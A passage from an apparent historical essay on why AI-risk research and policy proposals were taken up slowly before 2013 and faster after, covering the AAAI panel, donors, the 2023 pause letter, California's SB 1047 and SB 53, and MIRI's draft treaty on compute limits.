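A research agenda also differs from a government programme. The 1990 law included agencies, deadlines and budget reports, and neither *Creating Friendly AI* nor the agendas of 2014 to 2016 had any of these. The missing parts were not especially hard to write. McGinnis, the law professor, sketched most of them in 2010 when he proposed federal grants for friendly AI, to be awarded by panels of scientists. His proposal had no detailed list of research questions, but combined with the institute's questions it would have made a modest policy proposal.

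### Doable problems

This section has so far considered only what officials count as a solution. The sociologist Joan Fujimura's study of how scientists decide what to work on suggests that they have their own test.

*The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988) calls a problem "doable" if a scientist can assemble everything needed to finish it, including money, laboratory space, trained staff, suitable techniques and an audience for the results. The problem also has to produce publications fairly soon, because careers and grants depend on them. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would refuse anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years.

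Fujimura wanted to explain why so many cancer laboratories took up the same approach around 1980. The approach combined a theory that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes, with a set of techniques for cutting, copying and moving DNA. Until the mid-1970s, researchers had no way to test theories of cancer at the molecular level. Once the techniques had become standard, a laboratory with a different speciality could adopt the theory and methods together with much less trial and error. The NIH supported 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 with $103.2 million in 1987.

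Stuart Russell's missing technical framework resembles the first half of this package, but the second half mattered just as much. *Creating Friendly AI* lacked that second half, whereas *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could rely on tools its readers already used every day. MIRI's agenda was also doable, but for far fewer people.

On this view, whether a research agenda counts as a solution depends on who is reading it. The same document may be a solution for a graduate student, a gamble for a donor and useless to a senator. This is the most sensible of the three positions, because the institute's main audience before 2013 was not the officials Kingdon studied, but it stretches Kingdon's term "solution" a long way. Fujimura's own case also illustrates a risk of this view. By 1984, researchers were joining the oncogene bandwagon mainly because it was a bandwagon. Scientists may also choose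 a problem because they can finish it, and it is much easier to build a robot that avoids vases than an AI that nobody can fool or corrupt.

### The four documents compared

The table shows what each kind of reader could have done with the documents when they appeared, and how well that action meets Kingdon's tests of feasibility, values, cost and acceptance.

| | A legislator | A donor | An AI researcher |
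|---|---|---|---|
| *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 | Nothing to enact | Give to the institute: affordable, but feasibility unknown | Add a few design features early; most of the theory fails on feasibility |
| CEV, 2004 | Nothing to enact; a law requiring it would fail on feasibility | Give to the institute: affordable, but feasibility unknown | Think about one half-stated problem; the rest fails on feasibility |
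| Hibbard's draft rule, 2003 | Redraft it and introduce a bill: the goal fails on feasibility, the enforcement might pass, acceptance is doubtful | Pay for lawyers or a campaign: affordable, but acceptance is doubtful | Improve the threshold or the happiness test; a poor fit with the values of its first readers |
| Agendas of 2014 to 2016 | Fund the research, after adding an agency and a sum: could pass all four | Fund teams that apply: passes all four | Start on a proof or an experiment: passes, though MIRI's problems suit few people |

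Several of these entries are debatable. "Nothing to enact" is slightly harsh but closer to the truth than any alternative. A legislator in 2001 could in theory have read Yudkowsky's "selective support" as a request for public research money, and the nanotechnology law suggests that Congress was not too embarrassed to mention superhuman AI. But Yudkowsky asked for support for the institute and for independent efforts, and few people outside his circle could have applied for a grant.

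Donors gave the institute money even though neither of the first two documents said what a given sum would buy. Their donations show that they trusted the people there or shared their worry, but not that the institute's plans were fundable.

Hibbard's draft is the hardest to classify, because it was specific enough to enact but still fails the tests. In form it was much closer to a solution than the other three, and its inspectors and licences resembled what governments already did with nuclear power. But nobody had yet invented the chip lock, and the happiness clause fails on feasibility, since Hibbard later gave up the goal. Licensing private projects would mostly have meant paying inspectors, but the strict version called for rival government projects, which no budget committee would have funded to meet a danger it had never discussed.

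The researcher's entry for *Creating Friendly AI* may be too severe. Someone in 2001 could probably have run a crude version of the 2016 vase experiment, which needs little more than a small grid and a simple learning program. But nobody had set up the problem as an experiment with a measure of success, and a student who did would have struggled to find a supervisor, a grant or a journal. By Fujimura's standard, these gaps matter as much as missing software.

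None of the three later agendas contained a draft law or a budget line for a legislator to use, but officials could still use their subject matter. The federal government's 2016 research plan for AI used the language of a research agenda when it described building human ethics and values into AI systems as "an open research area". GCRI (2022), a think tank on catastrophic risks, quotes this description approvingly. The plan committed no money by itself, and its wording does not show that officials took the idea from MIRI or from Amodei and his colleagues.

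### How scholars decide that a proposal is ready

Political scientists who apply Kingdon's theory have tried to make judgments about whether a policy stream is "ready" less subjective. Herweg and colleagues ask researchers to identify the policy community, collect the ideas its members have developed, and follow how those ideas fared as specialists argued over them. A person belongs to the community if they contribute ideas that other members know about. The policy stream is ready if at least one available alternative meets all the criteria for survival.

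Their examples show that a scholar's ability to trace a community depends heavily on the records. A scholar studying the failed attempt in the 1970s to give Scotland and Wales their own assemblies had to piece the community together from government papers, party reports and bills. In the 1990s, supporters of Scottish devolution met in one body, the Scottish Constitutional Convention, and its proceedings record how the proposal developed. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Before that, there were mailing lists and a few books and articles, and almost no officials were involved.

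By this method, the policy stream was fairly clearly not ready before 2013. If the community was the people who argued on Yudkowsky's mailing list, they mostly disliked Hibbard's rule, and Friendly AI failed on feasibility. If it was the AI profession, hardly any of its members were working on alternatives. Grants of the kind McGinnis wanted come closest to an exception because they were cheap and feasible, but there is no sign that specialists had discussed them enough to accept them.

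By late 2016, scientists had signed an open letter in favour of research funding, donors had provided it, and a White House committee had recommended it. No rule about how companies should build advanced AI had received similar support.

However, Herweg and colleagues' criteria cannot be used to decide whether a research agenda is a solution, because they apply to alternatives, and a scholar has to decide beforehand whether "fund more research" is one. Acceptance by decision-makers is also difficult to judge when nobody has asked them. Scholars normally look for evidence of it in interviews, memoirs and hearings, but there are almost none for the documents of 2001 to 2004. No legislator seems to have considered Hibbard's rule, so it did not fail with legislators as Clinton's energy tax did.

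Critics have complained that the theory works like a "deus ex machina", because once a policy has passed, it is easy to say that it must have been ready. Herweg and colleagues therefore recommend also studying windows that opened and closed without result. One study they cite compares the privatization of British Rail in 1993 with six opportunities between 1974 and 1992 when it was not privatized. A comparable test for AI risk would need occasions before 2013 when officials were looking for ways to address advanced AI and found only a theory of how to design it.

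## Did other causes delay uptake before 2013?

AI researchers, though not officials, held an inquiry of this kind. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of leading researchers to examine fears about the long-term future of AI and consider whether the field needed guidelines or policies. Most of the panel thought the fears were unjustified.

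A shortage of concrete, fundable proposals is one possible reason uptake came so late, but there are at least two others. AI may have been too weak for the danger to seem real, or researchers may have ignored the warnings because they had a low opinion of the people giving them.

These explanations predict different things. If a lack of proposals delayed uptake, people who turned the Singularity Institute down should have complained that they had nothing to fund or work on, and uptake should have come soon after somebody wrote a good plan. If the limited abilities of AI delayed it, sceptics should have pointed to the state of the technology and become more interested as it improved, regardless of what advocates wrote. If the advocates' low standing delayed it, the same argument should have done much better once a respected person made it.

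### The AAAI panel, 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then AAAI's president, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. The members included Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, and two researchers whom GiveWell interviewed in 2014, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich. Nobody on the list worked for the Singularity Institute. AAAI asked the panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

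The members split into three groups covering long-term concerns, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Six of them presented highlights to other researchers that July, according to the programme of IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). The chairs published an interim report in August.

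*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to draw attention to more immediate problems. The other groups suggested work on privacy, criminals' use of AI in computer viruses, and who should pay when an autonomous system causes unforeseen damage.

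The chairs picked Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, but they did not think the two situations were alike. The biologists had faced a new and fast-moving technique, while AI scientists openly described their field's progress as "somewhat disappointing".

The panel suggested some research and did not complain that the problem had no solution. Members agreed that better ways of understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate how likely one was. Verification later became one of the four main technical headings in the 2015 research priorities. So in 2009 some of the most respected people in the field could already name part of the later agenda, but they did not think it was urgent. This counts against the idea that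 a missing agenda was the main obstacle.

It is harder to tell whether their reason was the weakness of AI or the low standing of the people giving the warnings. Stuart Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that the panel had mainly concluded that the technology was too far off to be a present concern. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The interim report partly supports both accounts. It gives the panel's verdict but not the argument for it, although members had wanted to share their reasons with the public.

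### Russell's list of barriers

Russell thought the key obstacle to research on AI risk was the lack of a technical framework, but he also gave GiveWell four reasons why researchers paid the subject little attention. Better proposals would have addressed some of these reasons more than others.

The first cause was that AI risk was associated with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials. Another document from the same people would have done little to change this. A published proof or experiment might have done more, because readers can check it without trusting its author.

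The second cause was defensiveness among AI researchers. Russell told colleagues who resented the warnings that society would tolerate advanced AI, like nuclear power, only if people thought it was safe. A draft law such as Bill Hibbard's would probably have made researchers more defensive. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky still worried that talk of risk could turn researchers who opposed regulation against discussing the subject at all.

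Researchers would have had to set aside other work to study AI risk, and this was the barrier that a fundable proposal could most easily have lowered. A busy researcher can take on a distant problem more easily with a grant that pays for a student.

Finally, the field was large and fragmented, and no international body offered definitive guidelines on how to design highly intelligent systems. A draft code of practice would at least have given such a body something to discuss. AAAI had asked its panel to consider guidelines, but the interim report contains none.

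Russell's suggested remedy, a retreat for a dozen researchers, would have cost much less than the Singularity Institute's $270,000 surplus in 2010. Finding a dozen suitable people willing to come would have been harder, given the lack of interest Russell found at his own workshop in the late 1990s. Although he blamed a missing framework more clearly than anyone else, he also thought the case for waiting had weakened since then, because progress in many areas of AI had sped up.

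### What changed between 2012 and 2015

In October 2012 a deep neural network, a learning program with many layers of simple units, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Selman's slides describe a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers in these years, mainly because machines were at last starting to see and hear. Researchers who developed earlier methods for planning and reasoning had assumed that something else would supply the perception. Selman wrote that Thrun's 2005 driverless car drove around "blind". Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were now investing on a scale unprecedented in the field.

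Selman is a good witness because he had co-chaired the sceptical panel. He attributed the change to progress in AI and mentioned no new argument about risk. He also wrote that researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching had "no consensus on what should be done". By his account, the lack of a solution became a problem after people had started to worry.

AI research as a whole was also growing rapidly. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), a study of publication records, shows that citations accelerated after 2013 and the number of papers after 2015. Safety research would therefore probably have grown somewhat even if researchers' opinions of it had stayed the same.

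*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles and found that discussion of AI had increased sharply since 2009, with worries about losing control of it growing in more recent years. General interest in AI therefore began to rise about five years before the first large new donors appeared, and was not enough to attract them.

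In July 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines much more intelligent than humans might arise and why they would be hard to control. It became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it that August and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking had published a newspaper article on the subject in May with Russell and two fellow physicists, and in December he told the BBC that full AI could end the human race.

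*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, presents the warnings from Hawking and Bostrom as a response to accelerating progress in AI. This is plausible for Hawking but less so for Bostrom, who was already writing about superintelligence when AI was weak. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a chapter on the field's donors and organizations, Campos and Schiff trace much of Bostrom's book to ideas that his institute and the Singularity Institute had discussed for more than a decade. Progress in AI is probably a better explanation for the book's wide readership than for his decision to write it.

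### The order of events

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | AAAI panel reports that it is sceptical | No uptake |
| August 2011 to summer 2012 | Singularity Institute publishes a plan and priced projects | Proposals |
| May 2012 | Karnofsky declines to recommend the institute | No uptake |
| October 2012 | Deep neural network wins ImageNet contest | AI progress |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | AI progress |
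| January 2014 | GiveWell begins to investigate AI risk | Early interest from a donor |
| May to August 2014 | Hawking, Russell, Bostrom and Musk give public warnings | Standing |
| December 2014 | MIRI publishes its technical agenda | Proposals |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter and Musk's $10 million | Proposals, standing and uptake |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Proposals |
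| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | AI progress |
| 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Uptake by governments |

The institute had priced its projects more than two years before Musk's gift, which suggests that a plan with prices was not enough to bring in large new donors. But many researchers distrusted the institute, and a similar plan from Russell's department at Berkeley might have done better.

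The technical agendas also could not have caused the earliest interest, because Russell was giving warnings and GiveWell had begun its investigation months before MIRI published the first one.

The timing doesn't show whether uptake grew because AI improved or because the warnings came from better messengers. Both changes happened between late 2012 and early 2015, and each probably made the other more effective, since a warning from Hawking is easier to believe when computers have just learned to recognize objects in photographs.

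An earlier publication allows a rough comparison. In 2008 Oxford University Press, which later published *Superintelligence*, brought out *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with Bostrom as co-editor and a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI. The argument had a respectable publisher then too, but AI was still disappointing, and the AAAI panel dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion the following year. This suggests that respectability was not sufficient by itself. (The comparison is imperfect, because one chapter in a long academic volume reaches far fewer people than a bestseller.)

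### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky refused to recommend the institute in 2012, but by 2016 he was running one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that his most important question had been why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned.

He gave a fuller explanation in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. When he first heard the institute's ideas in 2007, he felt unqualified to judge them, so he looked for endorsements and found hardly any. He assumed that any important subject had experts, and that the experts on this one had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. His best guess at their objection was his own distinction between tools and agents.

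This began to change in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. They described colleagues who had no interest in the institute's concerns, or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, but who did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. By June 2014 he was guessing that researchers were inactive for no good reason.

The reception of *Superintelligence* did the most to change Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing without much success, though Bostrom stated it more clearly and carefully. He would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it received much praise, Russell agreed with part of the argument, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing. None of the researchers he came across made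 his argument about tools. The Puerto Rico conference then settled the matter for him, although he did not read the open letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom.

This is strong evidence that standing mattered, at least to this donor. The message had barely changed, but he was impressed by how other people received it. Progress in AI was a secondary reason. It made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might not be able to see how the programs worked. He also mentioned that MIRI had improved its operations, but did not credit its plans or budgets.

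Karnofsky's account also helps to explain the AAAI panel. He concluded in 2015 that no academic field had real expertise on the risks of advanced AI. If he was right, the panel's members were experts on AI but had no special knowledge of those risks. Karnofsky had taken researchers' silence as a sign that they had an unstated argument, but the panel's published verdict did not contain one either.

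People often misremember why they changed their minds, but documents from the time support Karnofsky's account. He had complained in his 2012 critique about the lack of endorsements, and in March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". His belief that his social circle played only a minor part is harder to check. One of his housemates had worked at Bostrom's institute.

In another 2016 post, on whether to make AI risk a priority, Karnofsky put more weight on proposals. He wrote that he had long considered the cause important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation was whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. The two accounts are consistent if endorsements persuaded him that the risk was real but he still had to decide whether money could reduce it.

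Two things reduced his doubts about that. He now gave at least a 10% chance that AI would transform society within 20 years, so current research was more likely to be relevant. He had also learned of open technical problems that people could work on immediately, such as how to stop a program from tampering with its own reward. He thought that without such problems it would be difficult to build a community of researchers, a view close to Russell's.

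Karnofsky also admitted that a lack of "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could assess quickly, had made him hesitate. The shortage of fundable proposals slowed him down even in 2016, but once he believed in the cause, he went ahead anyway and planned to spend staff time finding or creating such grants.

The Future of Life Institute's grant programme shows how much a concrete opportunity could help at that stage. According to *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* by Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025), its staff put significant time into their $1.2 million contribution to the programme and then came to believe that the cause could justify a full-time hire.

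### Donors

Some donors, such as Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, supported the institute when it had few endorsements and no detailed plan. Better proposals might have persuaded people like them to give more. Karnofsky and Musk, by contrast, cited the opinions of AI researchers, which the institute could not have supplied by writing a budget.

Campos and Schiff call 2015 a turning point for philanthropy on AI risk, largely because of Musk. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a database of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, similarly lists almost no funding before 2014 and about $128 million in grants from 2014 to 2019. Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety rose from $1.19 million in 2015 to $43.2 million in 2017, although $30 million of the later figure was a single grant to OpenAI. The database is less reliable for the early years, since it omits the several hundred thousand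 dollars a year that donors were giving the Singularity Institute, but that amount is far smaller than the later funding.

### Scientists

AI researchers seem to have needed more than permission to take the subject seriously. When Karnofsky's organization asked 35 of them for a conversation in early 2016, 25 agreed. Most had not spent much time on the risks, and the staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. A few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined, so the sample was probably less sceptical than the field. Still, many researchers apparently had no objection to the subject but were not working on it.

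Recent histories differ on what started technical AI safety research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, finds that publications grew from 2016 and attributes this partly to deep learning. Both causes were present in 2016, so the date alone does not support one explanation over the other.

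Later figures are more informative. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts the safety papers that AI conferences accepted:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

In 2020, still only one in 200 AI papers was about safety. Safety should have become a sizeable part of the field within a few years of 2016 if the lack of an agenda had been the main thing holding scientists back. The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release and long after respected researchers had signed the open letter.

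However, besides making the danger seem closer, better AI gave researchers programs to experiment on, along with jobs and grants. The weakness of earlier AI was therefore one reason why good proposals were scarce. The institute could not have written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2003, though it could have written a clearer budget at any time.

A ban on autonomous weapons is the best example of a policy proposal that did attract AI researchers. Human Rights Watch emailed Russell in 2013, and he became a vocal supporter of a ban, according to TIME's *Stuart Russell*. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that thousands of people, including Horvitz and Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, had signed a 2015 open letter calling for one. The request was specific, and signing took a minute. But the ban also concerned weapons that engineers could nearly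 build, and an established human rights group had been campaigning for it, so support wasn't limited by the weakness of existing AI or the low standing of the advocates.

### Governments

Governments took the longest to respond. Campos and Schiff say policymakers became aware of AI's risks after ChatGPT's release, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* shows governments becoming a major source of funding only in 2023. Britain's safety institute and the taskforce that preceded it account for about $159 million of that database's total. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people working on AI safety outside technical research, including on policy, rose from about 100 in 2022 to 500 in 2025, while the number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600.

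By 2016, officials could already draw on research agendas, private money and warnings from famous scientists. The White House recommended long-term safety research that year, but large-scale funding came only after millions of people had used ChatGPT. Britain announced its safety institute within a year of ChatGPT's release.

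## Would policy proposals have been taken up?

A bill on advanced AI would almost certainly have failed in 2005, when hardly any officials took the danger seriously. Under Kingdon's theory, it might still have been worth writing, because a proposal that officials ignore can prepare them for a later policy window, such as the one that opened for AI in 2023.

### Drafting early and legislating early

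American health insurance shows how softening up can work. Supporters of national health insurance introduced a bill in Congress in 1943 and repeatedly failed to pass it. In the early 1950s, officials narrowed the proposal to retired people. Congress passed this narrower version as Medicare in 1965, after an election had given its supporters large majorities. By then most legislators knew the proposal well, and it had been revised in response to two decades of objections.

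AI proposals might have improved in the same way. Bill Hibbard's 2003 draft rule drew its most serious objection on the day he posted it, but he never published a corrected version. If people had kept revising it, they could have removed the clause about human happiness long before 2023, leaving the licences, inspectors and limits on computing power. They would also have got to know congressional staff.

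The case against early rules is that they would have been unworkable and hard to undo. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young and easy to control, nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, control has become difficult. A US law of 1986, for example, let investigators read email without a warrant once it had been on a server for more than 180 days. This made some sense when storage was costly and people left only abandoned messages there, but it stopped making sense once people kept all their mail online, and the clause was still in the statute decades later.

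Anyone writing rules for AI in 2003 would have faced an even less certain future. Nobody knew then that the most capable systems would be neural networks trained on vast amounts of text. A law written for the AI people imagined at the time might have covered programs that rewrite their own code but not language models.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one favours circulating drafts and the other opposes enacting them. A draft that nobody adopts does little harm, but if a political opportunity arises suddenly, officials may adopt the draft with its mistakes still in it. Early drafting is therefore safest when specialists keep criticizing and revising the text, and before 2013 very few people were willing to do that for AI.

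### The ideas of 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and thousands of others signed. The letter did not explain how anyone would check that companies had stopped. No leading company paused training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

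Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *TIME* a week later, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would track every advanced chip and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. In 2001 he had argued that a ban would stop only the people who obeyed it.

In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. The senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, included licensing in a short framework that September, but Congress did not pass it. In articles from 2016 and 2017, two American lawyers, Matthew Scherer and Andrew Tutt, had already each outlined an agency to certify or approve AI systems.

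Thresholds for the total computation used to train a model, like the European Union's, got furthest. They make sense only if more computation reliably produces more capable models, which became clear around 2020. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed thresholds, registration and licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of its safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so Biden did not need Congress to pass a new law.

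This is roughly what Kingdon would have predicted, since the most developed idea went into effect eleven months after ChatGPT's release and the least developed one was not adopted. But a duty to report also burdens companies far less than a licence or a pause, so readiness may not have been the main reason it was adopted.

Hibbard had combined a computing threshold, licences and chip controls in a single mailing-list post twenty years earlier. There is no sign that the people who wrote the 2023 proposals had read it. Work before 2013 contributed to those proposals more through people and institutions than through texts. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Jaan Tallinn, a Singularity Institute donor, had co-founded the organization behind the pause letter.

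That weakens the case for early drafting, since specialists managed to reinvent the main ideas within a few years of needing them. Nor was Biden's order hard to undo. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The number 10²⁶ outlived the order, because others had already copied it:

| Text | Operations used in training | What the text requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | More than 10²⁶ | Report the model and its test results to the government |
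| Center for AI Policy's model bill, April 2024 | At least 10²⁴ | Register the plan and test every month; get permits if the model is dangerous |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | More than 10²⁶, at a cost above $100 million | Write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors |
| California's SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 10²⁶; the main duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents |
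| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | More than 10²⁴ | Do not train the model |

### A complete bill without a sponsor

In line with Kingdon's theory, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a full bill in April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group wrote in *Model Legislation* (2024) that it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of the bill.

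The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024). It would create a federal agency, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate, and sort AI systems into four levels of concern. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, for example, would be at the second level. Before training it, the company would have to register who will train the model, where, for what purpose, with how much computation, and what scores it expects on the agency's tests. It would then have to test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, the company would have to stop training and report it.

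The model now counts as a high concern, so the company needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the finished model and its release. A substantial change to any of these requires a new application. Makers of specialized systems, such as those for weather forecasting and fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages. The agency would also have emergency powers.

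Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called this "abjectly unconstitutional" and remarked that the people behind it were "pretty new to policy". Mowshowitz thought Duffield was raising a false alarm, but had many criticisms of his own. He considered the threshold too low, but was more worried that officials would score each application on loosely defined factors, including the company's reputation. A company could spend a fortune on preparations without knowing what score it needed, and officials could favour firms they liked. He wanted more fixed requirements.

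Policy proposals would have been difficult to write. In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write a law that would make an AI safe and that a court could enforce. The bill avoided this problem by leaving most of the safety standard to the agency, as governments often do when they regulate things they do not fully understand. But that requires a lot of trust in the agency, and the bill's critics lacked that trust.

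No member of Congress had sponsored the Center for AI Policy's bill when the group released it, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). When a bipartisan group of senators published a "roadmap" for AI policy that spring, the Center complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* that the roadmap "has no destination" and pointed to its own bill as an alternative. In April 2025 the Center proposed a revised bill built around testing requirements. The next month its director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for donations because the group was running out of money, and it seems to have closed soon afterwards.

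The Center for AI Policy published the complete text of a bill while Congress was paying attention, but no member sponsored it. Having a bill did not guarantee funding either. The group had too few donors to keep promoting its proposal, while the Singularity Institute had donors in 2011 without having a bill.

### California's second attempt

State legislators were more receptive. Advocates often move an issue to whichever institution seems friendliest, a tactic Signé calls "venue shopping". In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 with backing from advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety.

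The bill mainly required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could sue developers who did not. Among AI researchers, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. The AI company Anthropic objected to penalties for companies that had not yet caused any harm, arguing that nobody knew enough about AI safety to prescribe good practice. Wiener removed a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the penalties, and the legislature passed it.

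Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he asked a group of experts, including Li, to recommend a better approach. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency. Wiener used their advice in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

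SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious risks. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law does not set a safety standard, and it gives no official the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

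This is the best evidence for softening up in the history of AI policy. A bill failed, its author and its critics revised it, and the second version became law nineteen months after he introduced the first. Others then copied it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a leading AI developer's plan for a federal law that would turn SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into a national standard, then stop states from making their own. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

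The revision also removed most of what the first bill's supporters had wanted. Softening up makes a proposal acceptable partly by weakening it, and a weak enough proposal may no longer solve the problem. The weaker law may still have been a sensible first step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that his company had backed transparency laws the year before, but that "now the risks are clearly here". He wanted binding rules modelled on aviation, including mandatory technical tests.

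SB 53 has a loose precursor from before 2013. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky mentioned a duty to report publicly on Friendliness, but only in passing, and he did not draft anything.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI had spent two decades on research. By January 2024 its leaders thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they made policy and public outreach the priority. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had taken part in a Senate forum on AI the month before. MIRI also set up a technical governance team to work out how an international halt could function.

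The team's draft treaty appeared in 2025 as a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI explained that members of both houses of Congress had asked what "concrete and specific legislative proposals" would help. It said that some proposals would be stepping stones, easier to pass but less beneficial, while others would deal with the core of the problem, and it had much more to say about the second kind.

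The team published a fuller version that November, with these main provisions:

- **A coalition.** The United States and China would lead it, and other countries could join.
- **Limits on training.** Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²².
- **Control of chips.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in a registered, monitored facility. Members would also track new chips from the factory.
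- **Limits on research.** Members would ban work that brings superhuman AI closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** Inspectors would check compliance, and members could act against violators, with force as a last resort.

The chip limit and the training limit fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Running at full speed without a break, they would reach 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small unregistered cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban. (One H100 happens to run at the threshold Hibbard chose in 2003, so MIRI's limit is 16 times his.)

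The treaty avoids several of the problems that Yudkowsky saw in regulation in 2001. Inspectors can count chips and operations, whereas he doubted that they could verify whether an AI's design was safe. A ban would also be harder for small groups to evade than he expected, because training the best models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which come from very few factories. This approach would not have helped in 2001, when researchers did not know how much hardware a powerful AI would need.

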